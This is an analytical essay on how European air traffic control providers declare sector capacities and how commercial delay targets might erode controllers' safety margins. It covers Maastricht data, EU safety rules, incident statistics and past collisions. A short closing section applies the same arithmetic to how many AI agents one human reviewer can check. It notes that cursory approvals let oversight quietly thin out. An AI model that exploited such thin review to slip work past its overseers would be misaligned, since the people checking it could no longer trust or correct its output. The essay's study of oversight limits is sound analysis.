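| Open a second sector | 0 | 33 |
| Declare 42 | 280 | 42 |
| Declare 44, or keep 40 and let every flight in | 0 | 44 |

The figure for the second sector assumes that half the flights cross both parts of the divided airspace, so each team handles 33 of the 44. Rerouting two flights an hour has almost the same effect on the delay statistics as raising the declared capacity to 42, but only raising the capacity gives the team more traffic.

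### More teams

Hiring makes no difference to a sector's controllers until the provider uses the new people to open another sector or give the existing teams more rest. It is also slow, because controllers take years to train, but some delay has no other good remedy. According to EUROCONTROL's *Network Operations Report October 2025* (2025), the Marseille control centre had notable delays in its eastern group that month because it could open only a limited number of sectors.

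Opening a sector reduces each team's traffic but adds handovers between teams. If each team in the example can take 40 flights an hour and half the flights cross both sectors, the two teams together can handle 53, so doubling the staff raises capacity by a third.

*ACC Capacity, Cost and Overload Avoidance Trade-Offs* (Wangnick, 2020) measured this effect at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre, where Wangnick worked. The centre controls the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany, which it divides into three groups of sectors. It changes the number of open sectors through the day. Each open sector has two controllers at the screens, but the centre needs an average of 3.3 on duty to keep it open.

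Wangnick found that the average number of aircraft per team was highest when a group had two sectors open, and fell as the centre split the airspace further. In 2017 the Brussels group tried a seventh sector and handled fewer aircraft on average than with six. These figures are for actual traffic, so the lower average may be partly due to times when the seventh sector was open but less traffic came than expected. Wangnick concluded that in the densest airspace, lack of staff was no longer the main cause of delay at the busiest moments, and that only a higher capacity per sector would help, for example through automation.

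IATA, the airlines' association, blamed Maastricht's 2018 delays on a shortage of controllers. In its note on that year's delays, it said the centre had not increased their number since 2013 and could not staff all its sectors. IATA and the centre's own analyst both had an interest in their explanations, but they could both be right. A centre may lack the controllers to open a fifth sector on a Tuesday morning and still gain nothing from opening a seventh on a Friday afternoon. By 2025 Maastricht was recruiting more than 100 controllers, according to AVweb's *EUROCONTROL MUAC Handles Record Summer Traffic* (2025), so its managers evidently thought more staff would help.

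Raising the declared number can also save staff costs, even on days without delay. In Wangnick's data, the average number of aircraft per open sector at Maastricht rose from 8.3 to 9.3 between 2017 and 2019. For any given number of open sectors, the average rose by less than one. Most of the gain came from slightly higher capacities in the larger sectors, which let the centre use two or three teams at times when it had previously needed four or more.

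### Less work per flight

A provider can also make each flight easier to handle. It can separate climbing traffic from cruising traffic, move a crossing point away from a sector boundary, or change the boundaries so that one team sees a conflict from beginning to end. *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026) describes a more flexible version, in which the provider restructures its sectors to suit the traffic flow or opens sectors where they are most needed.

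Better tools can have the same effect. In a question session that ICAO (2025) recorded, Vern Payne, answering for the FAA, listed automatic data exchange between centres, conflict detection, airspace alerts and datalink, which lets controllers send pilots text instead of speaking. In the Brazilian radio formula example, a team can handle eight aircraft at a time with six radio exchanges per aircraft. If datalink replaced one of the six, the formula would give 9.6. The real gain would be smaller, because controllers also need time to write and read messages.

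The European Transport Workers' Federation says spending on new technology has not delivered what its promoters promised. A new system can reduce capacity temporarily, as one in Paris did in November 2024. A provider that raises its declared capacity on the day it installs a tool is relying on a benefit its controllers may not have yet.

Rerouting does not change the work per flight but gives some flights to another team, which helps if that team has room. EUROCONTROL's *Overview of the performance of the European aviation network in Summer 2025* (2025) estimates that moving traffic away from forecast storms, under plans agreed in advance, saved at least 720,000 minutes of delay that summer. It also reports that when neighbouring sectors are already full, flights avoiding a storm cause further capacity delays there.

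### Using up the margin

Suppose a simulation with EUROCONTROL's CAPAN tool set the example's capacity of 40 flights an hour. At that level the team has 42 minutes of recorded work in the hour, or 63 seconds per flight, and 18 minutes in reserve. If the provider declares 42 and nothing else changes, recorded work rises to 44.1 minutes and the reserve falls to 15.9, so a 5 per cent increase in traffic reduces the reserve by 12 per cent. At 44 flights the reserve is 13.8 minutes, 23 per cent less than at 40. The real loss is probably greater, since the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of aircraft.

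Part of the reserve exists because flights arrive unevenly. Wangnick found that the number of aircraft in most Maastricht sectors closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random arrivals produce, even though flow control limited the hourly rate. Flights take off a few minutes early or late, climb at different speeds, and change course when controllers in earlier sectors intervene. To avoid too many peaks, a centre must keep its average load at about half of what a team can safely handle. Maastricht's average was about nine aircraft per sector, and its monitoring values were nearly twice that.

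If the number of aircraft in a sector follows an exact Poisson distribution with an average of nine, the sector contains more than 18 aircraft 0.24 per cent of the time. With an average of 9.5, that rises to 0.43 per cent. An increase of less than 6 per cent in the average nearly doubles the time above 18.

Maastricht has two monitoring values for each sector, one for a load that a team can sustain and a higher one for short peaks. In one sector that Wangnick examined, the number of aircraft exceeded the sustainable value 1.3 per cent of the time and the peak value 0.3 per cent of the time, or about nine minutes and two minutes a day if the sector is open for twelve hours. These minutes were not necessarily overloads, because the values include a margin for errors in the traffic forecast. *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* requires demand to stay below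 capacity at all times, but even a well-run centre does not always achieve this aim.

A provider can safely reduce the margin when airlines keep more closely to their take-off times, because traffic is then more predictable and the provider can plan nearer to the limit without more frequent peaks. If forecasts have not improved, a smaller margin means more peaks for controllers to handle.

Letting in traffic above the declared number has the same effect on the team as raising that number. A flow desk may have good reasons to allow it, for example when a peak will last ten minutes and the traffic is simple. But if the desk regularly lets in 44 flights while the declared capacity stays at 40, the declared figure doesn't show that the workload has risen. Anyone looking for commercial pressure therefore has to examine the traffic that teams handled as well as the capacity that providers declared.

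### What earns a higher number

In the example, each flight takes 63 seconds of work, so the team reaches its 42 minutes at 40 flights. If datalink or a simpler route cuts the work to 60 seconds per flight, the team reaches 42 minutes at 42 flights, which is enough to justify raising the declared number from 40 to 42. Without that saving, the team would have to use its reserve to handle the two extra flights.

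A third possibility is that the old number was too low. Traffic may have become simpler over the years, or the original analysts may have been too cautious. The provider can then reasonably declare 42 without changing anything in the control room, but it needs evidence about workload, such as a new study showing that flights already take 60 seconds of controller time.

The Network Manager's advice for summer 2026 mostly concerns capacity increases that require providers to improve their operations. EUROCONTROL's overview of summer 2025 ends its list of priorities with "tangible sector capacity increases", which the other measures on the list are supposed to support. Those measures include recruitment, better rosters, new sector boundaries and more use of datalink. Datalink and better boundaries might allow one team to handle more traffic safely. Recruitment and better rosters don't do that,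 but they let a centre open more sectors.

That condition is easy to overlook. Airline Economics' *European air traffic grew 3.3% in summer 2025, with fewer delays* (2025) summarises EUROCONTROL's recommendations to providers as recruiting more controllers and increasing sector capacities. A manager who read only this summary could conclude that higher declared numbers are a goal in themselves.

Providers also commit to capacity in advance, in the Network Operations Plan. In July 2026 EUROCONTROL called it "particularly critical" that they keep those commitments during the busiest weeks. Caribbean News Digital's *Europa registra su verano más intenso en tráfico aéreo* (2026) reports that by September, 45 of Europe's 68 control centres were on course to reach their planned year-end capacity. The other 23 have to choose between admitting that they will miss the plan and declaring the promised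 number anyway, for example if a datalink project that was meant to provide the extra capacity is late.

### Whether a new number needs a safety assessment

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) requires providers to assess the safety of changes to their "functional system", meaning the people, procedures and equipment that provide the service. The provider identifies what could go wrong, sets safety criteria, and analyses the risks against them. It reduces any risk that is too high, checks that the changed system meets the criteria, and decides what to monitor afterwards. It must also notify its national authority, which may review the provider's case before the change goes ahead.

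A new radar display, a redrawn sector or a datalink procedure clearly falls under this rule. A higher capacity figure on its own is harder to classify, because the definition of the functional system does not mention capacity. A provider could argue that the figure only describes what the system can do. Flow desks adjust monitoring values from day to day, and they could not carry out a full assessment each time.

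The opposite argument is that the declared number is part of a procedure, because it determines when flow staff restrict traffic and so how much work controllers get. On this view, a permanent rise from 40 to 42 needs an assessment, even if a one-afternoon adjustment does not. This seems the better reading, since a permanent increase affects controllers in much the same way as a procedure that gives them more work. But the definition is loose enough for a provider to disagree.

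National authorities have to sort changes into categories, which gives providers some influence over how much scrutiny they receive. Romania's civil aviation authority, AACR, distinguishes changes that affect the functional system from changes to services or management that do not, and some changes in each group need its prior approval. A provider might present the same increase in declared capacity as a new operating procedure or as a routine update of a planning figure. Classification was also difficult under the previous rules, and *Change Determination Process* (2008) offered guidance on deciding whether an event counted as a "change" under them.

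An increase that does not receive the full assessment may still have to go through the provider's ordinary safety management. *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATS* (2017), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), says that small providers should have a documented process for identifying changes that could harm safety. In larger providers, the safety action group, if there is one, should assess the effects of operational changes. These checks are useful, but they leave the judgement with the organisation that benefits from the higher number.

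Payne said that the US FAA re-evaluates declared capacity after significant changes to airspace, procedures or capabilities, sometimes using an estimate until it has enough data. The FAA would therefore find a number that a change had made out of date, but not necessarily one that someone had raised while the system stayed the same. European authorities could cover that case by requiring a workload study for every permanent increase.

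### When the number is too low

If the team in the example can safely handle 42 flights an hour and the provider declares 40, airlines suffer 392 minutes of needless delay on every afternoon like this one. The provider has little reason to correct the mistake, because the delay penalty is capped, a collision would be a disaster, and its controllers benefit from a low number. A low number also attracts less attention than a high one, because it is less likely to lead to an accident and an investigation.

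Declaring too low a number for one sector can increase the risk elsewhere in the network. Flights that avoid the restriction add to the traffic in neighbouring sectors, which may have less room.

Airport capacities, which are easier to compare than those of en route sectors, show signs of caution and local choice. *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management* (2025) describes the FAA's published arrival and departure rates as conservative figures for traffic management, below the absolute limits. *Capacity and Throughput* notes that Heathrow and Munich, with two runways each, declare higher capacities than Barcelona and Zurich, which have three each. These numbers reflect local constraints and public policy as well as what controllers can handle. En route sectors have no runways and disturb fewer people on the ground, so the comparison shows only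 that a declared capacity can be lower than the physical maximum.

For control centres, the Performance Review Commission's benchmarking reports provide the main comparison. They break productivity down as follows:

flight-hours per controller-hour = average aircraft per open sector ÷ controllers on duty per open sector

In 2017 Maastricht had 8.4 aircraft and about 3.3 controllers on duty per open sector, or roughly 2.5 aircraft per controller. In its report for that year, which Wangnick quotes, the Commission found that Maastricht's sectors could contain twice as many aircraft on average as those of centres with similar staffing. The Commission could not fully explain the gap, but suggested differences in working methods, flexibility, culture and management as possible reasons.

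The average doesn't show what a centre declares, though airlines could take it as evidence that the other centres declare too little. Maastricht has high sector capacities and also keeps its open sectors well filled. Another centre could have the same declared numbers and half the productivity because it opens sectors earlier than it needs to. The traffic differs too, since Maastricht handles only upper airspace, while many other centres also deal with flights climbing from and descending to airports.

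Standfuss, Fricke and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of Performance in European ATM*, compared providers, mostly with data from 2016, and found that efficiency depended significantly on traffic patterns and airlines' decisions. They also thought that changes to airspace structure could bring significant improvements. Low productivity is therefore a poor reason to order a provider to raise its sectors' capacities, though it does justify studying those sectors.

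Comparisons within a centre are more convincing, because the equipment and training are the same. The French finding that teams in Marseille's eastern group restricted traffic differently from teams elsewhere is good evidence of this kind. Workload measurements from the restricted hours would strengthen it. If controllers regularly had 25 minutes of recorded work in an hour when flights were waiting on the ground, the limit was probably too low, but if they had 42, the delay was preventing overload.

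### Maastricht's summer of 2026

Maastricht more than halved its summer delay in 2026 while traffic stayed broadly unchanged, at 842,259 flights from May to September (Orban, 2026, *EUROCONTROL’s Maastricht centre more than halves summer air traffic delays*). Its delay from June to September 2025 was already below the target of 0.31 minutes per flight, according to Travel Extra's *Eurocontrol Maastricht handled 677k flights June to September* (2025). If the two years' figures are comparable, the average for 2026 was less than about nine seconds per flight.

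A fall in traffic can't explain the improvement. Better weather may explain some of it, since EUROCONTROL reported fewer severe weather incidents in early July, but average flow delay across Europe fell by only 17 per cent from June to August. New recruits probably explain little because training takes a long time, though trainees who started a few years earlier could have qualified by then.

Better rosters are another plausible cause of lower delay. CANSO's *Summer 2025* (2025) credits better rosters, better-timed sector openings and procedures for bad weather with helping to reduce delay across Europe the year before. These measures put existing teams where the traffic is, without requiring controllers to handle higher peaks.

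A small rise in declared capacity could also have halved the delay. In the queue example, raising capacity by two flights an hour was enough, and so was rerouting two. An investigator could therefore learn almost nothing about the cause from the size of the improvement, and would instead compare the two summers' monitoring values and sector opening hours. If the values stayed the same and more sectors were open at busy times, Maastricht reduced the delay by supplying more teams. If the values rose, the investigator would next look for a workload study.

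### Gradual drift and how to detect it

A single unjustified rise of 5 per cent might be harmless. A series of small increases is more dangerous, because each one seems safe when nothing went wrong after the last. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained how organisations can move towards an accident this way without anyone intending to take a large risk.

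Rasmussen pictured everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the first fails economically, one that crosses the second gives staff more work than they will accept, and one that crosses the third has accidents. Managers look for savings, which moves the organisation away from economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both kinds of adjustment can bring the organisation closer to an accident.

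People usually can't see exactly where the safety boundary is. When a system has several layers of protection, people can weaken one without any visible effect because the others still work. Rasmussen used disasters such as the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry capsizing to show how ordinary decisions by people in different places could combine to weaken protections in this way.

Air traffic control fits part of this picture well. Delay and cost are visible every day, but the point at which a team becomes unsafe is uncertain. Pilots, collision warnings and the controllers' skill can prevent an accident even when a sector has too much traffic. A provider could therefore raise a sector's declared number from 40 to 42, get through the summer without an accident, and treat 42 as a proven safe starting point for 44.

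But controllers and managers have opposite interests in the declared number, so Rasmussen's model doesn't predict that it must rise. Controllers' attempts to reduce their effort can weaken safety in other ways. In France, for example, controllers were allowed to skip part of their shifts, which left fewer people available to open another sector if traffic was heavier than expected.

Evidence of drift would have to cover several years. One sign would be a sector whose declared capacity rose repeatedly although its routes, tools and measured workload stayed the same. The pattern would be more suspicious if the increases followed bad delay figures, or if "temporary" increases became permanent, while reports of overload never led to a reduction. Evidence against drift would include declared capacity that fell as readily as it rose, or a documented fall in the work per flight.

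The most obvious statistic, the share of time that traffic exceeds the limit, can be misleading because the limit may change. Suppose a sector has an average of nine aircraft and a peak limit of 18, and arrivals follow the Poisson pattern. Traffic exceeds the limit 0.24 per cent of the time. The provider then raises the limit to 19, and the average grows to 9.5. Traffic now exceeds the limit only 0.20 per cent of the time, so the sector appears safer even though the time with more than 18 aircraft has risen from 0.24 to 0.43 per cent. An auditor has to measure each year's traffic against the original limit, and then check whether the work per aircraft has changed.

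The rise in Maastricht's average load from 8.3 to 9.3 aircraft per open sector is a good case for such an audit. It could have come from better use of controllers, as Wangnick's account suggests, or from a gradual loss of margin. The Network Manager already receives the flight paths and sector opening times needed to audit any European centre, though its flight paths are slightly less accurate than the centre's own. Wangnick recommends that whenever centres set sector capacities, they monitor how often traffic exceeds them, and that the EU consider requiring this under the performance scheme.

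## What the safety record shows

No two airliners have collided over Europe since July 2002, when a passenger jet and a cargo plane hit each other near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The EU's performance scheme began in 2012, so no such accident has happened under it.

This good record is weak evidence about declared capacity, because collisions are so rare. If the risk before the scheme was one collision every fifty years, and economic pressure then raised it to one every ten, there would still be about a 25 per cent chance of getting from 2012 to the end of 2025 without a collision. Finding out whether sectors have become less safe therefore requires looking at more frequent events or at controllers' workload itself, and the scheme's safety target covers neither.

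### A grade for safety management

The safety target is a minimum level for how well a provider manages safety. The provider answers a questionnaire on five subjects: safety culture, safety policy and objectives, risk management, safety assurance (checking that precautions work) and safety promotion (training and communication). Each subject gets a level from A to D, with D the best. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1688* (2024) requires every provider to reach D in risk management and C in the other four by the end of 2029, the levels the Performance Review Body and the aviation safety agency EASA recommended in 2023.

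The national authority checks providers' answers to the questionnaire. Poland's authority, ULC, reports that the questionnaire for 2025, the first year of RP4, took providers and ULC's staff significantly more time than before because it was new.

A provider that fails even a small part of one question misses the target for that subject. But none of the questions measures how many aircraft controllers handle, so a provider could earn a D because it has excellent procedures for finding and reducing risks, and still have a sector that is overloaded every Friday in July. A provider whose controllers are never busy could get a B because its documentation is poor.

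The Performance Review Body said the RP3 questionnaire did not specifically address human performance, and it wanted the RP4 targets to support progress on it. Other EU law already had rules on managing controllers' fatigue. Including them in the grade is an improvement, but controllers can still be tired under a good system for managing fatigue.

Most providers have found the target easy to reach. In RP2, 28 of 31 providers met it, and the Performance Review Body concluded that some of the levels were "not challenging enough" because most providers had reached them in the first year. The RP3 questionnaire was harder, but by 2022 half of the 36 providers had reached the risk management level required by 2024.

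The RP4 version is harder still, and the Body assumed that an average provider would start one level lower than it finished RP3. A provider that drops from D to C in 2025 may therefore be no less safe than before. The changes keep the target meaningful, but they also mean that the grades cannot be used to track safety from 2012 to today.

### No payment for safety

The Performance Review Body also treats the safety target as a "control mechanism" for the effects of the other targets. If a provider cuts costs or takes more traffic, a mature safety system should detect any new danger and deal with it. This is sensible, but it relies on the provider's own staff to notice that a declared capacity is too high and on its managers to lower it.

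Missing the Union-wide safety target triggers no automatic payment under the European Commission's 2019 regulation, because its financial incentives cover only delay and, if a country chooses, environmental or local targets. The formula for the delay bonus doesn't include the safety grade.

| What the scheme measures | Binding target in RP4 | Automatic payment |
|---|---|---|
| En route delay | Yes | Penalty, and in some countries a bonus |
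| Cost | Yes | Provider keeps most savings and bears most overspending |
| Maturity of safety management | Yes | None |
| Separation infringements and runway incursions | No, monitored only | None |

Paying providers for safety results would give them a reason to misreport those results. If a provider earned money for having fewer incidents, its managers would gain whenever a controller decided not to report one. A payment for high grades would encourage flattering answers to the questionnaire. Without such payments, however, a manager who raises a declared capacity can see the financial benefit in the accounts, while the reasons not to raise it are legal and professional, plus the cost of an accident that will probably never happen.

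The two monitored rates, for separation infringements and runway incursions, count events closer to actual danger. A separation infringement occurs when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, which in en route airspace usually means less than five nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet vertically. A runway incursion occurs when an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission, so it has little to do with en route sectors.

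Separation infringements and overload can each occur without the other. A pilot may mishear an instruction on a quiet night, causing an infringement when controllers are not overloaded. A team may also handle far too many aircraft for twenty minutes, postpone everything that can wait, and keep them all apart, in which case the statistics show that period as safe.

### Spain's incident rate

Spain is a useful test because its traffic has grown well beyond its pre-pandemic level. EUROCONTROL reports that European traffic as a whole was still 4.3 per cent below its own pre-pandemic level in 2024. ENAIRE's *2025-2027 Service Charter* (2026), the Spanish provider's yearly report on its own commitments, gives the number of incidents per flight hour controlled, weighted by severity.

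Class A, the most serious, covers incidents in which there was a risk of collision and someone's last-resort action, a warning system or luck prevented one. In class B, safety was not assured but no collision was imminent. In class C, there was no real risk of collision, though there might have been in other circumstances.

The 2025 rate was 11.64, below the limit of 13.3. The last column below estimates the change in the weighted total from ENAIRE's changes in rate and traffic, assuming flight hours grew as fast as traffic.

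| 2025 compared with | Incident rate | Traffic | Weighted incidents in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | −34% | +19% | about −21% |
| 2023 | −12% | +13% | about −1% |
| 2024 | −22% | +5% | about −18% |

The figures also imply that the rate rose about 13 per cent from 2023 to 2024, so part of the fall in 2025 reversed that rise. The comparison with 2019 is more impressive. Some investigations were still open when ENAIRE published the figures, so the final rate may differ slightly.

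ENAIRE exceeded its delay limit in the same year. Capacity, staffing and strikes caused an average of 0.68 minutes of en route delay per flight, against a limit of 0.38. One would expect this if the provider held flights on the ground when it lacked the capacity to handle them safely.

But ENAIRE also introduced a tool at the Madrid and Barcelona centres that warns controllers of conflicts some time ahead, added a short-term conflict alert for the approach to Tenerife North, and improved its management of controllers' fatigue. Any of these changes could reduce incidents even if controllers handled more traffic at once. The Spanish figures are good evidence against the claim that pressure to cut delay inevitably leads to more recorded incidents, but they don't show whether particular sectors have lost some of their safety margin.

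### How a good rate can hide a smaller margin

A provider spends most of its hours well below the danger point, and those hours largely determine the average. In the earlier Poisson example, a small rise in the average load raised the share of time with more than 18 aircraft from 0.24 to 0.43 per cent.

Suppose an incident is ten times as likely in a minute with more than 18 aircraft as in any other minute. If the risk in an ordinary minute is 1, the average risk is 0.9976 × 1 + 0.0024 × 10, or 1.022, before the rise and 1.039 after it. The number of minutes with more than 18 aircraft has increased by almost 80 per cent, but the incident rate has risen by only 1.7 per cent. A new conflict alert could easily prevent more incidents than those extra minutes add, and the published rate would then fall.

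Chance makes small changes even harder to see. If a provider averages 20 serious incidents a year and its underlying risk rises by a fifth, it can expect 24, but ordinary year-to-year variation is larger than that difference. If incidents occur independently, an analyst would need about eleven years of data before the change and eleven after it for the difference to reach two standard deviations, a common threshold for statistical significance.

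National incident totals are therefore a poor way to check a declared capacity. Comparing incidents in the same sector at different traffic levels would be better, but a single sector has few incidents. Overloads happen more often, and they are more direct evidence of whether the declared capacity is right if they are recorded reliably.

### What a rise in overload reports means

Controllers can report an overload whether or not two aircraft came too close. ENAIRE says that in 2025 it developed new methods for investigating overloads, but it doesn't describe the methods or give the number of cases. The new methods could mean that overloads had become more common, or just that ENAIRE had become better at studying them.

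The number of reports is ambiguous in the same way. If a centre has 20 real overloads in a year and controllers report half of them, it records 10. If a manager then persuades staff to report 80 per cent, it records 16, a rise of 60 per cent with no change in safety. If real overloads instead rise to 30 and tired or discouraged controllers report only a third, it still records 10.

The *Annual Safety Report* (2025) from FOCA, Switzerland's aviation regulator, records over 12,500 incident reports for 2024, significantly more than in previous years. Reported incidents in commercial and general aviation rose by about 20 per cent, runway incursions by 32 per cent and aircraft damage by 21 per cent. The causes are hard to separate, but European traffic grew by only about 6 per cent that summer, so extra flights probably explain little of the increase.

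Better reporting could explain much of the rise. It explains the damaged aircraft less convincingly, because people have less choice about reporting damage than about reporting a near miss, so some of the increase was probably real. But the Swiss total also includes drunk and violent passengers, and damage can have many causes unrelated to air traffic control, so the total is not good evidence that Swiss sectors were too full.

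Controllers also have to trust that a report won't be used against them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2803* (2024), the new framework law for the Single European Sky, calls for countries to uphold "just culture", the principle that staff should not be punished for honest mistakes but remain responsible for gross negligence. A provider that improves its just culture should expect more reports at first, so the safer policy will look like a failure if the provider has also promised its board fewer overloads.

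Over-reporting is also possible, because controllers who want more colleagues or a lower declared capacity have a reason to report busy but manageable hours as overloads. An investigator can check a report against flight paths and radio recordings to see how many aircraft were in the sector, how many conflicts the team had to solve, and whether calls from pilots went unanswered. Checking a random sample of unreported busy hours would be just as useful, because it would show how many overloads are missing from the statistics.

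### What accident investigations have found

The Überlingen collision is the clearest European example of an accident in which staffing played a part. Two controllers were on night duty at the Zurich centre of the Swiss provider Skyguide, but one had gone to rest, leaving the other to work at two workstations. Maintenance had taken the main telephone line out of use and weakened the collision warning on the screen. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and one crew followed his instruction to descend instead of the onboard warning system's instruction to climb.

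The German investigators criticised Skyguide's management for tolerating single-controller night work for years. Traffic was light, so nobody would have spotted the danger by counting aircraft per hour. Declared capacity is based on a full team and working equipment, and the controller had neither that night. The accident happened ten years before the performance scheme began, so the EU targets cannot have caused it. Staff and managers had got used to a convenient arrangement, an example of the drift in Rasmussen's model.

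EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) credits safety management with making the industry safer, but treats the accidents since the end of 2024 as a warning. One accident in that period bears directly on declared capacity. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. One controller in the tower was handling both the helicopters and the runway traffic.

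The US National Transportation Safety Board mainly blamed a helicopter route that ran too close to the approach path and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also listed as contributing factors an arrival rate that the airport could not sustain and airlines' flight scheduling, which together strained the tower's controllers. The arrival rate is the number of landings per hour that the authorities plan for, and is the airport's equivalent of a declared capacity.

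This case comes closest to a documented link between airlines' commercial decisions, an excessive capacity figure and a fatal accident. It still differs considerably from the hypothesis about Europe. The United States has no delay bonus like the EU's, the accident involved an airport tower instead of an en route sector, and scheduling flights to fill the available capacity is different from asking to raise it. But the investigation shows that a declared figure can stay too high for years while the airport appears to work normally.

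Serious incidents are more common than accidents and could provide better evidence. EUROCONTROL (2025) analyses class A and B incidents from 2024 to find out which safety functions failed. Its data come from the providers, which know most about what happened but have reputations to protect. To test for commercial pressure, an analyst would need to match each incident with the sector's declared capacity, any recent increase in it, the actual traffic and the number of open sectors. A cluster of incidents in the months after unexplained increases would be strong evidence of a problem.

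Investigations of delay have a different purpose. When Britain's aviation regulator found that NATS had too few controllers for Stansted and Luton, it identified late flights as the harm. Delay caused by a staff shortage shows that controllers limited traffic at least to some extent, since accepting all of it would have caused less delay.

None of the European evidence described here documents a provider raising a declared capacity to an unsafe level because of an EU target, a bonus or a request from airlines. The European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), which would benefit from publicising such a case, gives none in the safety chapter of its position paper, arguing only in general terms that cost cuts and rising traffic endanger safety. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because an overload that ends without an accident may never become public, and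 usually only the provider knows why it changed a sector's limit.

### What controllers say

Surveys of controllers can reveal some of the pressure that doesn't appear in incident statistics. NASA surveyed more than 3,000 US controllers for the FAA around 2010. A third considered fatigue a high or extreme safety risk. Nearly one in five said they had made a significant error in the previous year, such as letting aircraft get too close, and more than half of those blamed fatigue.

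These results show that fatigue can be a serious problem where European targets don't apply. A European survey that found equally tired controllers would not prove that the performance scheme was responsible. Night shifts, overtime and long-standing staff shortages could produce the same answers, although cost targets may contribute to the overtime and the shortages.

Researchers would have to ask more specific questions to test for production pressure. Have managers discouraged controllers from requesting a restriction? Did anyone raise a sector's limit without consulting the people who work there? Do controllers expect criticism if they open a second sector and the traffic doesn't come? Anonymous answers from centres just above and just below their delay targets would be especially useful, because these centres do similar work under different financial incentives.

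Statements by staff organisations can't replace such a survey. In ATCEUC's *RP4 Performance Plan Assessment* (2025), two union bodies and four professional associations expressed "serious concerns" about how the Commission was assessing national plans. The group's breadth matters because it includes engineers and flight information staff as well as controllers. But these organisations want more staff and investment, and their statement can't show how many controllers have felt pressed to take too much traffic.

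### The dispute over safety targets after 2029

The binding safety target is due to disappear in RP5, which starts in 2030. The European Parliament and the Council adopted the new framework regulation in October 2024, and it provides for binding targets only on climate and environment, capacity, and cost-efficiency. In June 2025, when the change was already law, the ETF wrote that the Commission "signals its intent" to stop setting binding safety targets, and said it firmly opposed this.

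Under the new law, the scheme will still monitor safety through indicators that the Commission defines with EASA, and whoever sets the delay and cost targets must take these indicators into account. But no provider will have to reach a particular safety level under the scheme. The Commission can set Union-wide targets only in the three listed areas, so if the ETF wants binding safety targets back, it will probably have to persuade the EU's legislators to amend the regulation.

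The passages of the regulation on the scheme's purpose cover efficiency, continuity and better service, but give no reason for dropping the safety target. The most likely reason is that the target duplicated other rules. Providers already need a safety certificate under separate EU law, and the authorities can enforce its requirements whatever the performance scheme contains. The new regulation also aims to bring the Single European Sky rules into line with that law. Another possible reason is that the target achieved little in RP2, when nearly every provider met it. Both reasons are inferences, and the Commission may have had others.

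The certification rules remain compulsory, so the ETF overstates the change when it argues that voluntary compliance and loosely defined indicators would lead to dangerous differences between countries. But the EU would lose a common minimum grade that applies to every provider and must appear in each national plan. Managers would also have a weaker argument when negotiating next year's budget, because a binding target is more persuasive than an indicator that is only monitored.

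In the ETF's May 2025 press release *Rising Traffic Demands Binding Safety Targets and Urgent Investment in ATM Staff*, the chair of its air traffic committee warned of a repeat of that month's chaos at Paris-Orly, or worse. A radar failure there had forced the authorities to cut flights. A safe system should reduce traffic when equipment fails, so the example supports the case for investment better than the case for safety targets.

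The ETF's more detailed proposals for RP5 include binding European targets, compulsory safety indicators in every national plan, and a yearly safety report that EASA's analysts would prepare after consulting operational staff. The ETF also wants an indicator of how well providers manage change, including whether staff took part in decisions. This indicator could be useful if it covered permanent increases in declared capacity, which may otherwise not receive a full safety assessment.

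The ETF's ideas for "positive" measures are weaker. It complains that the present system relies too much on counting incidents, but the binding target is a grade for safety management, which is one of the positive measures the ETF asks for. It also suggests counting flights completed without an incident. If 100 out of a million flights had an incident, the new figure would be 999,900, which gives the same information but makes changes harder to see.

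A less noticed part of the new law could affect declared capacity more. It requires bonuses and penalties to be proportionate to how far a provider is from its target. If the Commission replaces the capped RP4 penalty with one that keeps rising, the worst performers will have a reason to remove every minute of delay they can. They could recruit, but they could also raise declared capacity, just as the binding safety target ends. Under the regulation, however, the incentives must not impair a provider's ability to meet its obligations under EU aviation safety law.

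The detailed rules were still in preparation in late 2026. In April the Commission launched a study of how the current scheme works and what could replace it, with a survey open until the end of May, according to the European Commission's *Study on the development of the Single European Sky* (2026). The Commission's *Invitation to the stakeholder consultation workshop on RP5* (2026) then announced discussions in Brussels on 15 and 16 September. Neither notice mentions safety targets. The ETF was still campaigning on the wider reform in spring 2026. Its *Environmental Modulation of Air Navigation Service Charges* (2026) cautions against putting cost-efficiency and traffic growth ahead of staffing and capacity.

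The old rules still apply because the EU kept them in force for RP4 when it repealed them in 2024, so providers must reach their C and D grades by the end of 2029. After that, much depends on which safety indicators the Commission and EASA choose. If they included the time each sector's workload exceeds a fixed limit, and published the limit and any changes to it, regulators would learn more about overload from that indicator, even without a target, than they have from the binding grade.

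## Does the precedent carry over to limits on AI agents per reviewer?

An agents-per-reviewer limit, the number of AI agents one person should check at a time, can come from the same arithmetic as a sector's capacity:

agents per reviewer = minutes available for checking per hour ÷ (items per agent per hour × minutes per item)

Suppose a reviewer keeps the same reserve as a controller in a CAPAN simulation, which leaves 42 minutes of work in the hour. Suppose also that each agent produces two items an hour that need a person's decision, such as a finished piece of code or a request to delete a file. If a careful check takes seven minutes, the limit is three agents. If the reviewer only glances at each item for a minute, the limit is 21. An approval given after a glance looks the same afterwards as one given after a careful check, so an organisation can drift from three agents to 21 without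 anyone deciding that it should.

One reviewer could not read every line from even a single agent that wrote code continuously. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of code a minute, while a person who is concentrating reads 20 to 40. At those rates, each agent would need between three and a half and ten reviewers. Any limit above one agent per reviewer therefore assumes that agents spend much of their time not writing code, or that reviewers leave much of it unread.

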